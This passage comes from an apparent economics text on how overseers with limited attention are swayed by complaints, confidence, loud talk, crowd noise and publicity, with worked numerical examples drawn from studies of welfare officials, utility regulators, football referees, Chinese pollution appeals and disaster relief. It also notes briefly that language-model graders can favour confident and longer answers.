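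Suppose the effort of reading ten cases matters as much to the judge as one correct verdict. Over 100 cases, she will read the investigation only if it gives her at least ten more correct verdicts than the 70 she gets by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor can then incriminate at most 20 innocent defendants instead of 30. The judge is no better off, because the extra correct verdicts only make up for her effort, but ten fewer innocent people are convicted. If the effort of reading ten cases mattered more to her than three correct verdicts, she would not read even a perfect investigation.

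In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, Dall'Ara (2024) finds a similar effect when the advocate does not know how much effort attention takes for the listener or how good the listener's alternatives are. In the paper's cases, the advocate reveals the bad news and blurs the distinctions among good results. The advocate blurs them less when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none.

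Competition can strengthen the effect. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, describe a doctor choosing between two companies' drugs. Each company decides how much to reveal about its own drug, and the doctor decides how much of that information to study. The paper cites an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice.

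Suppose a doctor is choosing between two companies' drugs. Each drug has a 50 percent chance of being good, and studying a drug takes so much effort that she examines only one. She reads until she is 75 percent sure whether it is good or bad, then prescribes it if it looks good and the other drug if it looks bad. She ends up prescribing each company's drug half the time. If the first company hides its trials, she studies the second company's drug instead and prescribes the first when the second looks bad. She chooses as accurately as before and still prescribes the first company's drug half the time, so the company gains nothing by hiding its trials.

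Jain and Whitmeyer show that when attention takes enough effort, there is an equilibrium in which both companies reveal as much as the doctor would want if she controlled the information. When attention takes little or no effort, full disclosure by both is not an equilibrium. The result depends on the doctor being able to switch to another source that tells her equally well which drug to choose. Cotton and Dellis's policymaker had no such source on the major issue because its lobby stayed quiet, so she would have had to do the research herself.

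## Why do officials give way to people who might complain?

An overseer who cannot review every file, like the one at the benefits office, does well to review those that drew a complaint. But the official who makes the decisions knows that she chooses files this way. If a review could get him into trouble, he can avoid complaints, and therefore reviews, by giving applicants what they want.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

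*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave the two ways of choosing files their usual names. The overseer looks for bad decisions herself in a "police patrol" and waits for someone to report them in a "fire alarm" system. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) summarises the case for waiting. Administrative procedures give private parties ways to tell the US Congress when an agency departs from its wishes. Those parties do the work of finding out, so Congress needs fewer resources than it would for patrols. Congress may therefore be overseeing its agencies even when it seems idle, and officials who expect complaints may behave well enough that nobody has to make one.

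Congress also checks on agencies without waiting for complaints. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) counts more kinds of action as oversight than earlier scholars did, and concludes that Congress oversees agencies much more often than they had thought.

Alarms cover only the harms that somebody notices and has a reason to report. Suppose a commission lets an electricity company with a million customers charge $4 million a year too much. Each customer loses $4, which is too little to make complaining worthwhile. If the commission set prices $4 million too low, the company would lose the whole sum and would send its lawyers to object. Engstrom (2013) describes such unequal stakes as part of the classic account of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Some groups find it harder to organise than others, so the same interests keep winning.

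Even a loud alarm achieves nothing until a legislator acts on it, and Hall and Miler (2008) noted that scholars knew much less about individual legislators' decisions to act than about formal procedures. Alarms can also sound too often. In the US courts of appeals, three judges decide a case together, and a dissent by one can alert the Supreme Court that the other two have strayed from its doctrine. Cameron and Gordon cite work by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec on dissenters with extreme views, who may object to departures too small to be worth correcting. If they do so often, the Supreme Court may stop listening to them.

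### What a refusal risks

Prendergast asked how oversight driven by complaints affects an official's decisions. In his model, the official must grant or refuse a benefit that half of all applicants deserve. If the official makes an effort, his judgment of each case is right with probability q. Applicants know whether they deserve the benefit, and all of them want it. A review always uncovers the truth and corrects any wrong decision, and the official is penalized if he was wrong.

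Applicants complain only when an official has wrongly refused them. Those he rightly refused would gain nothing by complaining, because a review would confirm the refusal, and those he wrongly approved keep quiet.

Suppose he concludes that an applicant does not deserve the benefit. If he refuses it, he is wrong with probability 1 − q, and then the applicant complains. If he grants it anyway, he is wrong with probability q, but only a check on uncontested grants could expose him. He refuses honestly only if

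(1 − q) × share of complaints reviewed ≤ q × share of uncontested grants reviewed

Let q be 0.8, and let the overseer review 90 percent of complaints and 10 percent of uncontested grants. His chances of a penalty are

if he refuses: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

if he grants: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

So the official grants the benefit, although he is 80 percent sure that he should not. A heavier penalty would not change his decision, because it would make both risks worse in the same proportion.

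The overseer has good reason to review the two groups so differently, because a complaint in this model proves that the official made a mistake, while most uncontested grants would be correct if he were honest. Prendergast compares checking those grants to a police chief investigating everyone his officers did not arrest.

### Why a well-run agency may ignore true complaints

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are deserving. An official who followed his own judgment would approve 40 of the deserving applicants and 10 of the others, and the 10 deserving applicants he refused would complain. At the review rates above, however, he approves all 100, so half of the grants go to undeserving applicants.

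The overseer can give the official a reason to be honest in two ways. She can review 22.5 percent of uncontested grants, which raises the risk of granting to 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.18. Or she can review only 40 percent of complaints, which lowers the risk of refusing to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The table is based on the assumption that he is honest when the two risks are equal.

| Complaints reviewed | Uncontested grants reviewed | The official | Files reviewed | Mistakes left |
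|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Grants everything | 10 | 45 |
| 90% | 22.5% | Decides honestly | 20 | 9 |
| 40% | 10% | Decides honestly | 9 | 15 |

In the last row, the overseer ignores six of the ten complaints, although every one is true. She still ends up with a third as many mistakes as in the first row, and she reviews fewer files. But the six deserving applicants whose complaints she ignored are worse off. Firms that limit how much employees may lobby their managers accept a similar loss of information.

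Prendergast proves that the best policy combines the two remedies. In his main example, the cost of reviewing a group of files rises with the square of the share reviewed. If the overseer could count on the official's honesty, she would review every complaint and a share 1 − q of the uncontested grants. Those rates never make him honest unless he is always right. The best rates that do are

complaints: q / (1 − q + q²)

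uncontested grants: (1 − q) / (1 − q + q²)

When an official is right 80 percent of the time, the overseer reviews 95 percent of complaints and 24 percent of uncontested grants. When he is right only 60 percent of the time, she reviews 79 percent of complaints and 53 percent of uncontested grants. She therefore ignores more true complaints about the worse official, because he has more reason to fear a complaint and she has to reduce that fear further before he will refuse anyone.

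With this weaker official, she reviews 42 files per 100 applicants and corrects 26 mistakes, compared with 40 files and 28 mistakes if he had been honest regardless. When the official's judgment is right less than about 53 percent of the time, she does better if she abandons penalties, accepts that he will make no effort, and reviews every complaint.

Delay can also help. At the original review rates, the official would refuse honestly if he were 90 percent sure, because 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. If another month of inquiries would make him that sure, the overseer might insist on it even if the official's better judgment did not justify the wait by itself.

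All this makes the agency look bad to applicants, because it decides slowly, leaves some wrongful refusals in place and spends more time looking for wrongful grants. Prendergast warns against comparing such an agency with a department store, which can let customers choose. Society needs officials for decisions that it cannot leave to the people affected, such as whom to arrest or what grade a student gets. Those people also will not report mistakes in their own favour.

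Charging applicants can sometimes make them choose well. Patients who had to pay part of the price of a medical test might ask for it only when their condition was serious. But they would then be less well insured against illness, so an official who rations free tests may be better despite his faults. For emergency calls, however, it makes sense to let the caller decide whether a police officer comes, because ignoring a genuine call does so much harm.

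### Complaints must cost something

Complaints, like paid lobbying, help guide the overseer only if making them is a burden, but not so great a burden that nobody complains. Prendergast assumes that reviews are never wrong, so a tiny burden is enough.

Real reviews sometimes reach the wrong answer. Suppose the benefit is worth $1,000, and the overseer reviews 90 percent of complaints and gets one in ten of those reviews wrong. An undeserving applicant would expect to gain 0.9 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $90 by complaining, so he would stay quiet only if complaining cost him more than $90. A deserving applicant would expect to gain 0.9 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $810, so he would still complain if the cost were slightly above $90.

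### Fewer arrests in Los Angeles

Prendergast found evidence of officials giving way in Los Angeles after 1998, when the police department adopted a stricter complaints system and began punishing officers it found at fault. Complaints rose sharply, and within a few years the department had suspended or fired more than 10 percent of its officers. The annual rate before the change was below 0.05 percent. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half, and officers had become less willing to confront suspects.

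Arrests could fall because officers let guilty suspects go to avoid complaints, because they stopped making unjustified arrests, or both. The fall alone doesn't show how much of each happened. Prendergast also cites a press report that American tax auditors, worried about their jobs, cut back sharply on investigations after Congress increased its oversight of them.

### Mistakes that only the firm will publicise

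An official may fear complaints even if no overseer would punish him. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2009) describes officials who want to do right by the public but also want other people to think them competent. The economist George Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972 for regulators who pacified firms in the hope of being hired by them. The working-paper version (Leaver 2007) widens the motive to include the good opinion of professional peers and of employers in any field. It quotes a British health service manager who said after nearly 20 years that he had no intention of making a mistake that someone could criticise.

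Suppose a commissioner must decide whether to open a review that would cut an electricity company's prices. A cut is right if the company's costs are low and wrong if they are high, and low and high costs are equally likely. The company knows its costs, but the commissioner has only an indication of them. The indication is right 90 percent of the time if he is able and 60 percent of the time if he is less able. Half of all commissioners are able, and each commissioner knows which kind he is.

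The company can publish the truth about its costs or stay silent. It does best to announce that it will publicise any mistaken price cut and say nothing when the commissioner leaves prices alone. Outsiders can then judge every price cut, because silence after one means that it was justified. They cannot judge a decision to do nothing. If they expect every commissioner to follow his indication, they put the probability that he is able at

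after a justified cut: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60

after a mistaken cut: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20

after no cut: 0.50

If a less able commissioner's indication favours a cut, he can expect a reputation of 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.44 from making it and 0.50 from doing nothing. An able commissioner with the same indication can expect 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56 from making the cut, so he welcomes the scrutiny.

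If the less able commissioner cares enough about his reputation, he will sometimes leave prices alone when he believes he should cut them. He will not do this every time, because then only able commissioners would cut prices, and he could pass for one by cutting them too. With these numbers, he holds back in at most about 13 percent of such cases, even if he cares only about his reputation.

The company never publishes anything untrue, but it gains an advantage by exposing only one kind of mistake. The less able commissioner would follow his indication if the company publicised both kinds, because doing nothing would no longer protect him. He would also follow it if the company publicised neither, because he would have nothing to fear from a cut.

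### Longer terms and lower bills

Leaver compared this account with a version of regulatory capture in which the commissioner cares about money instead of reputation, and the company bribes him to leave prices alone when its costs are low. The two accounts predict opposite effects of lengthening a commissioner's term.

If bribery is the problem, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews of companies whose costs have fallen, because commissioner and company have more time to build up trust. If reputation is the problem, longer terms should lead to more reviews. The commissioner has more years in office to take satisfaction in a good decision, and it will be longer before he has to live on his reputation. Leaver's formula for how much he cares about reputation, relative to being right, is

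1 / [(1 + i)^(T + 1) − 1]

where T is his term in years and i is the interest rate. At 5 percent interest, this is 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year one. If a right decision is worth 1 to the less able commissioner in the example, he starts to hold back once the figure exceeds 3.3. He would therefore sometimes hold back on the shorter term but never on the longer one.

Leaver tested the two predictions using data from 1982 to 1990 on 99 electricity companies and their regulatory commissions in 39 American states. For each company and year, she recorded whether a new price review began. She treated a fall in the company's operating expenses as a sign that a price cut might be justified.

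Five of the states changed the length of commissioners' terms during those years, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies facing a review in those states dropped from 64 to 5 percent. In 24 states that kept terms of six years or more, it dropped from 57 to 25 percent. The 26-percentage-point difference between the two drops was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

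States that shorten terms may differ from the rest in other ways, and trouble at a commission could lead a legislature to shorten terms. Leaver therefore also studied changes within each company over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. She used earlier values of term length, reviews and costs as instruments, predicting later changes from them and relying only on the predicted part. Longer terms were still associated with more reviews, mainly where costs had been falling.

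She estimated the effect with a simpler model without instruments. In the working paper, lengthening a term from five years to six raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points for companies whose expenses had fallen most and zero for those whose expenses had risen most. Each additional year in the term was also associated with household prices 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower.

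Leaver valued this at about $20 a year for the average household, but that assumes a household used about 30,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is how much energy American homes then used from all fuels together. At 9,000 kilowatt-hours, which is closer to their actual electricity use, the saving would be about $6. The published article also reports more reviews and lower bills where terms were longer.

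### What the test leaves open

The records did not always show whether the commission or the company had asked for a review, and companies usually ask because they want higher prices. But if companies had requested the extra reviews under longer terms, prices should have been higher under those terms, and they were lower.

Experience is harder to rule out, because commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job and may open more reviews as a result. Leaver replies that reviews dropped as soon as states shortened terms, before any commissioner could have lost experience. This suggests that learning isn't the whole explanation, but she concedes that the only clean test would follow individual commissioners and compare equally experienced ones with different amounts of time left in office.

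Her evidence against capture applies mainly to bribery. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* argues that capture usually means unequal influence, and that large companies can reward a regulator more, and cause him more trouble, than small ones can. A fuller test would measure whether shorter terms protected large companies more than small ones. The company's opinion may also be the one the commissioner cares about, in which case the two explanations merge.

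Money appears to influence these commissions. *Power Play* (2023) compares states that legalised campaign contributions by utilities with states that did not. After legalisation, commissions allowed utilities a return on shareholders' investment 0.4 percentage points higher, worth about $4 million a year to each utility. Leaver accepts that commissions may be both influenced by money and afraid of criticism, and that companies may have found complaining more effective than bribery under the rules of the time.

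### Quieter complaints or a second complainant

The officials in Prendergast's and Leaver's models are not corrupt, and every complaint is true. The bias comes from generous mistakes that nobody has a reason to report. Both models therefore support reviewing decisions that drew no complaint, through routine checks in Prendergast's and independent public audits in Leaver's. Leaver would also have the auditors publicise good decisions.

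Prendergast and Leaver differ over what to do about complaints. In Prendergast's account, the overseer imposes the official's penalty, so she can make a complaint less frightening by ignoring it. Leaver's commissioner fears the opinion of peers and future employers, who can read about a complaint in the newspapers even if the overseer ignores it. Leaver would make him less dependent on their opinion by lengthening terms and appointing older career civil servants more often, though she stops short of recommending jobs for life. After scandals at Italy's central bank in 2005, the government proposed limiting its governor to five years. Leaver warns that this could make the bank more lenient towards the firms it regulates.

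Security in office also has drawbacks. Hauge finds in *Oust the Louse* that removing utility commissioners appears to lower later electricity prices. This is a reason not to treat longer terms as a complete remedy, but it doesn't contradict Leaver's result, since a state could combine long terms with a way to remove bad commissioners.

Leaver also favors helping people with the opposite interest make complaints. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) report that 33 states have set up publicly funded consumer advocates since the early 1970s. These advocates can take part in price reviews and appeal the results. Prendergast likewise notes that his model fits less well where someone can object to a wrongful grant, as a burglary victim can when the police fail to make an arrest.

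Such an opponent need not be very vigilant. At the original review rates, suppose someone reports just 16 percent of wrongful grants. The official's risk from granting a benefit against his own judgment is then

0.8 × (0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.1) ≈ 0.18

which is enough to make him refuse. The overseer must still be able to find out whether the opponent is right. Cameron and Gordon reach a similar conclusion about elections, where a challenger has every reason to expose an incumbent's failures. His charges can tell voters a great deal if they can check them at almost no cost. If they cannot, the incumbent can call the charges fake, and voters will often disregard them.

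## Do confidence and noise sway judgment when they carry no information?

An overseer who has nothing to fear from a complaint may still favour an advocate for sounding confident or talking more than everyone else. This is a mistake only if confidence and talkativeness are unrelated to being right. It is hard to know whether they are outside the laboratory, so psychologists often run experiments in which they set an adviser's confidence and accuracy themselves. Football refereeing provides another test, because crowds are loud whether or not a decision is correct.

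### Two advisers who are right equally often

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers' forecasts of the chance that various stocks would rise. In the version with 24 stocks, the advisers always agreed on the direction, and both were right about 18 of them. But the overconfident adviser gave more extreme forecasts, such as 80 percent when the moderate one said 65. Two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They also thought he knew more and had been right more often. Price and Stone proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser is a better one.

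The students' mistake was a subtle one. Suppose a stock really has a 65 percent chance of rising. Count a rise as 1 and a fall as 0, and penalise each adviser by the square of the gap between his forecast and the outcome. The average penalties are

moderate: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² ≈ 0.23

overconfident: 0.65 × 0.20² + 0.35 × 0.80² = 0.25

The moderate adviser does better overall when errors are squared, but the overconfident adviser comes closer to the outcome whenever both are right, which happened three times out of four in the experiment. A student who judged one stock at a time would therefore find the overconfident adviser more accurate in most cases. He would also have the smaller total error if she added up the errors without squaring them.

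The overconfident adviser does no harm to a listener who only needs to know whether a stock is more likely to rise or fall, because both advisers give her the same answer. He does harm an overseer who overturns a decision only when she is at least 75 percent sure it is wrong, because she would uphold the decision on hearing "65 percent" and overturn it on hearing "80 percent".

### When confidence is a reasonable cue

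Listening to confident people makes sense if they know how accurate they are and lose something by overclaiming. Suppose an expert is right 90 percent of the time when he feels sure and 60 percent of the time when he has doubts. Saying that he is sure gains him 1 in influence, and being caught wrong after saying so costs him 10. If the overseer later checks half of such claims, his expected losses from saying that he is sure are

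if he has doubts: 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2

if he feels sure: 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5

So the advocate admits his doubts when he has them, and his confidence is informative. If the overseer checks only a fifth of the claims, the losses fall to 0.8 and 0.2, and the advocate always says he is sure. His stated confidence then carries no information, like unchecked claims in the cheap-talk models.

Penalties do not help if the expert misjudges his own accuracy. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy often go together, but that the link is sometimes weak or absent.

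### What happens when listeners can see the results

Sah and her colleagues asked people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants made a guess, heard from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise it. The adviser named a ten-pound range and said how confident he was, averaging about 95 percent for some participants and 30 percent for others. He was either right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row. More accurate guesses improved participants' chances of winning a $100 prize.

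In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each guess. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate adviser's credibility at 4.00 if he was confident and 3.67 if he was not. They rated the inaccurate adviser lower if he was confident (2.23) than if he was not (2.84). The adviser's accuracy affected how far participants moved towards his advice, but his confidence made no significant difference.

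The second study, with 377 participants, varied how easily they could learn whether the adviser had been right. Some found out for free, some had to pay to find out, and some never found out. The table shows how far participants moved from their own guess toward the adviser's, on average, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
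|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Only the first difference was not statistically significant. Participants without feedback followed accurate and inaccurate advisers equally because they could not tell them apart. Their reliance on confidence was also reasonable, since they had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had removed the usual link between an adviser's confidence and accuracy.

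The participants who could buy feedback most resemble an overseer with limited time. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unconfident and 0.63 times when he was confident. A rationally inattentive overseer would also check less when she felt surer of the answer, but a bluffer would then face fewer of the checks that would expose him. Among participants who never bought feedback, the confident adviser moved guesses about twice as far as the unconfident one (0.83 against 0.42), while confidence made no difference among those who did buy it. Participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Feedback was also expensive, at one lottery ticket when a perfect guess earned two.

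Advisers can sound confident without claiming to be certain. LSJ's *Confident advisers valued over certain ones* describes 11 experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, in which 4,806 participants judged predictions about stocks, sports and weather. Participants generally preferred confident advisers, but did not dislike advisers just for giving uncertain advice. An expert who says firmly that the chance is 65 percent may therefore lose little by being honest about the uncertainty. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflect saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself left little doubt.

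### Talking more than one knows

In a group, assertive people can gain influence by speaking often, even if they never say how sure they are. In *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) had teams of students solve mathematics problems. Teammates thought the more dominant members were more competent than their answers justified. According to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*, the students who led had the same average score as the others on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Anderson explained that they "jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said".

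According to his figures in Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, the most dominant quarter of students gave answers 63 percent of the time and the least dominant quarter 36 percent, although the two groups were equally competent. Suppose 70 percent of each group's answers were right. Over 100 problems, a dominant student would give 44 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and a quiet student 25 right and 11 wrong. An observer who remembered only the right answers would think the dominant student was a much better mathematician. To correct for this, she would have to divide each student's right answers by the number of attempts, much as the council had to divide attendance at its meeting by each side's turnout rate.

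Some researchers suspect that the quantity of talk matters more than its quality, which they call the babble hypothesis. In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) recorded 256 students playing a military or business simulation in 33 groups of four to ten. Afterwards, each student named one to five people as leaders. Students who had spoken longer received more votes, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality, gender and role in the game.

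This result is weaker evidence of a mistake than Anderson and Kilduff's, because the researchers asked who had led, not who had been right. Someone who talks for half an hour while a group plans its work may really be leading it. MacLaren told Dolan (2021) that speaking time might stand in for a more important behaviour, and that findings are less consistent in groups where members' status is already known, such as from their formal position. An overseer hearing from officials with titles may therefore be less easily impressed by talk than students who have just met.

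In a more recent experiment, *Signaling with babble?*, Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues put 198 students into 38 teams for a simulated climb of Mount Everest. They assigned roles at random, and each role came with information that the rest of the team needed. Again, those who spoke more received higher ratings as leaders, according to LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025). But while men in MacLaren's groups received about one extra vote for being men, the Everest teams showed no significant difference between men and women who spoke for the same amount of time.

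### Referees and crowds

Football referees work amid crowd noise, most of it from home supporters. In *The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football*, Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002) asked 40 qualified referees to judge 47 challenges from a recorded English match. Some watched with the crowd noise and the rest watched in silence. Those who heard the noise were less certain of their decisions and called 15.5 percent fewer fouls against the home team.

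The referees in the experiment had no crowd to fear, so the noise must have affected how they judged what they saw. They may have treated it as information. Spectators watch from many angles, and a sudden roar can mean they saw a kick the referee missed. But home supporters shout for fouls by the visitors and keep quiet about fouls by their own side. A referee who treats a roar as evidence of a foul and quiet as evidence of none will be too lenient with the home team unless he allows for who is shouting.

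Crowd noise gives a referee much less information about added time, the minutes he adds at the end of a match to make up for stoppages, because he has been keeping time himself. *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) studied 750 matches in Spain's top division. Referees added about four minutes when the home team was losing by one goal, giving it longer to equalise, and about two when it was winning by one goal. They showed no such bias when a team led by more than one goal and extra minutes were unlikely to matter.

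Stoppages could explain some of this gap, but home and visiting teams both have reason to waste time when they are ahead, and the researchers controlled for cards and substitutions. The bias grew after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, and it varied with the size and make-up of the crowd. These findings fit better with referees wanting to please the people around them than with referees learning from them.

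The pandemic then forced teams to play in empty stadiums. *Home advantage during the COVID-19 pandemic* (McCarrick, Bilalić and colleagues, 2021) compared matches with and without spectators in 15 European leagues. Home teams earned 0.39 more points per match than visitors with spectators present, and 0.22 more without them. *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions during Covid-19* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2021) examined leagues in 17 countries and found that visiting teams received about a third of a yellow card less per match without a crowd, but found no clear effect on results.

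If referees had used the crowd for information and correctly allowed for its loyalties, their decisions would have favored neither team on average. Losing the crowd would have made those decisions less accurate without systematically helping the visitors. The shift in cards therefore suggests that crowds had been biasing referees. It is not proof, because crowds also affect players. A home team that attacks more in front of its supporters forces the visitors into more fouls, and a fair referee would then show the visitors more cards. The Spanish evidence on added time is less open to this objection.

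### Language models as graders

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, and these graders can also favour a confident manner. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, found that graders including GPT-4o, a 2024 model, tended to mark answers down for expressing doubt, even when the content was otherwise the same. Graders also tend to prefer longer answers. This is reasonable when the extra words add useful information, but some of the preference remains when they add nothing. Newer graders may behave differently. Researchers can measure both tendencies by changing only the wording of an answer whose correctness they know.

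### What feedback corrects

Feedback works best against an overconfident forecaster, provided it is free, unambiguous, and given soon after each claim. In Sah and her colleagues' experiments, participants who received such feedback stopped giving the confident adviser extra weight. When feedback cost something, most went without it, and the adviser's confidence continued to sway them. Price and Stone's students saw how the stocks had done and still preferred the overconfident adviser. However, they had no money at stake, and his errors were harder to spot than those of someone who is 95 percent sure and wrong five times in a row.

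People who overrate their own ability may keep their standing even after others find out. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, found that overconfident people gained status in both new and longer-lasting groups. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, found that group members still viewed overconfident colleagues positively after being shown how good those colleagues really were. A colleague who is less able than he claimed may still be useful to the group, unlike an adviser who is always wrong. The experiments on leadership votes do not settle whether people who gain standing by talking more would also keep it, because they did not test whether votes would change once members learned who had been right.

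Feedback about accuracy is least likely to help an overseer who already knows the right answer. A Spanish referee could read the time lost from his watch, but he still added two minutes more when the home team was behind. He would need protection from the crowd, or a reason to care more about someone else's opinion of him.

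## Do public institutions respond to volume and publicity?

The Spanish referees gave way to a crowd that could tell them nothing about the time. Local environmental regulators in China are in a similar position when someone complains that a large factory broke its emissions limits, because they already receive the factory's readings every hour. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) found that factories nevertheless polluted less after complaints, and much less when the public could see the complaints.

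### Complaints about Chinese factories

The readings come from automatic monitors at 24,620 plants, which account for more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. The readings are public. About a third of the plants exceeded a limit at least once in 2019. A local regulator must inspect a plant before punishing it and give it a month to improve before imposing a heavy penalty, which leaves room for leniency. Regulators told the researchers that local politicians press them to go easy on important employers, but that unrest over pollution could end their careers.

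The researchers randomly assigned one seventh of the plants to a control group, five sevenths to private appeals and one seventh to public appeals. They looked for new violations every day from May to December 2020. Graduate students, who did not know each plant's group, removed false readings, and volunteers from three environmental organizations then complained about the plants in the two appeal groups. Private appeals went to the regulator by direct message, government website or hotline, or to the firm by telephone. Public appeals were posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, that tagged the regulator's account. Both kinds used essentially the same wording.

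| Compared with the control group | Private appeals | Public appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 24% lower | 62% lower |
| Sulphur dioxide in emissions to air | No significant change | 12.2% lower |
| Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution | No significant change | 3.7% lower |

Public appeals cut the share of days on which plants broke a limit from 0.94 percent, the rate in the control group, to about 0.36 percent. These averages include plants that never broke a limit and so never drew an appeal. Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken limits in the weeks before the experiment. Most large polluters already owned the equipment they needed to comply, but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Running it could bring their emissions far below the limit, which helps explain how a post that took less than five minutes to write could have such a large effect.

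A second trial varied how popular the Weibo posts looked. The researchers paid a promotion company to add likes and shares to a random half of them. The promoted posts ended up with about ten likes and shares, and the others averaged fewer than one. Regulators replied to 15.5 percent of the ordinary posts, and the reply rate for promoted posts was about 6 percentage points higher. Replies to promoted posts were twice as long on average, counting no reply as zero words, and were about 65 percent more likely to include proof of a site inspection.

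The extra likes came from accounts the company ran. They did not measure how bad a violation was or how many citizens minded it, so a regulator who took them as a count of angry people was mistaken. He may still have had reason to worry, since a promoted post could reach more real readers.

Buntaine and colleagues think the regulators feared protests. Officials in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion is closer, responded more to public appeals than those who had just started. This evidence is only suggestive, because officials' stage in their term was not randomized. The researchers also added threats to some private messages. Threatening to tell a higher level of government made no significant difference, and neither did threatening to contact a newspaper, although the estimates for newspapers were less precise. If officials had mainly feared their superiors, as Prendergast's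 officials do, the threat to tell a higher level of government should have worked.

### Did other polluters get away with more?

Visiting one plant leaves inspectors less time for others, so the appeals might only have moved pollution around. To test this, the researchers assigned 95 percent of plants to the appeal groups in some cities and 70 percent in others. If enforcement had only shifted, control plants should have done worse in the 95 percent cities, where inspectors had more appeals about other plants to attend to.

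Their violations did not differ significantly between the two sets of cities. Plants in the appeal groups had about 20 percent fewer violations in the 95 percent cities, and independent monitoring stations there recorded 3.5 percent less sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air. Both differences were significant only at the 10 percent level.

The test does not rule out some kinds of displacement, because every city had some appeals and the comparison between firms covers only plants with automatic monitors. Inspectors may have spent less time on the 271,859 pollution complaints that other citizens filed during the experiment, mostly about bad smells or dirty water near their homes. The outdoor readings make a large shift towards smaller sources of sulphur dioxide unlikely, but they cannot show what happened to smells or rivers.

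The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research outside the journals, published two evaluations of the study in August 2023. The first, by Robert Kubinec, cites several papers on the errors that can arise when researchers compare groups over time and treatment starts on different dates. This is worth checking here because a plant drew its first appeal only when it broke a limit. The main estimates largely avoid the problem because they compare whole groups from a single start date, whether or not anyone had complained about a particular plant yet.

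In this experiment, loudness improved enforcement. It pushed regulators to apply a law they had been applying too leniently, and the volunteers complained only about violations the students had confirmed. Of the 12,596 violations in the raw data, only 5,366 were real. Campaigners who posted every alert would often have sent inspectors to plants with a faulty monitor or a halted production line, and inspectors might have visited those plants first if the posts had enough likes.

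Buntaine and colleagues calculate that publicly appealing every violation would cost about 170,000 yuan a year in labour. If each appeal worked as well as in the experiment, the reduction in pollution would be worth at least 360 million yuan, before subtracting what it cost firms. But ten likes were three or four times what such posts usually received, and regulators might stop noticing if every post had that many.

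### Disasters that competed with the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American television news covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, American television had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released American aid. He made no such declaration for the 1999 storm.

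Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tell this story in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, and test whether it is typical, using 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so comparing covered disasters with the rest would exaggerate the influence of news. They needed something that changed coverage without changing the need for aid, so they used the dates of the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that evening news programmes gave to their top three stories in the 40 days after a disaster. Neither was related to how many people a disaster had killed or affected.

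When the top stories took up 2.4 more minutes, the chance that a disaster made the news fell by 4 percentage points, and the chance that it received relief fell by 3. Out of 1,000 disasters, that is 40 fewer on the news and 30 fewer receiving aid. If the lost coverage explains all of the lost aid, then

effect of coverage on relief = 30 / 40 = 75 percentage points

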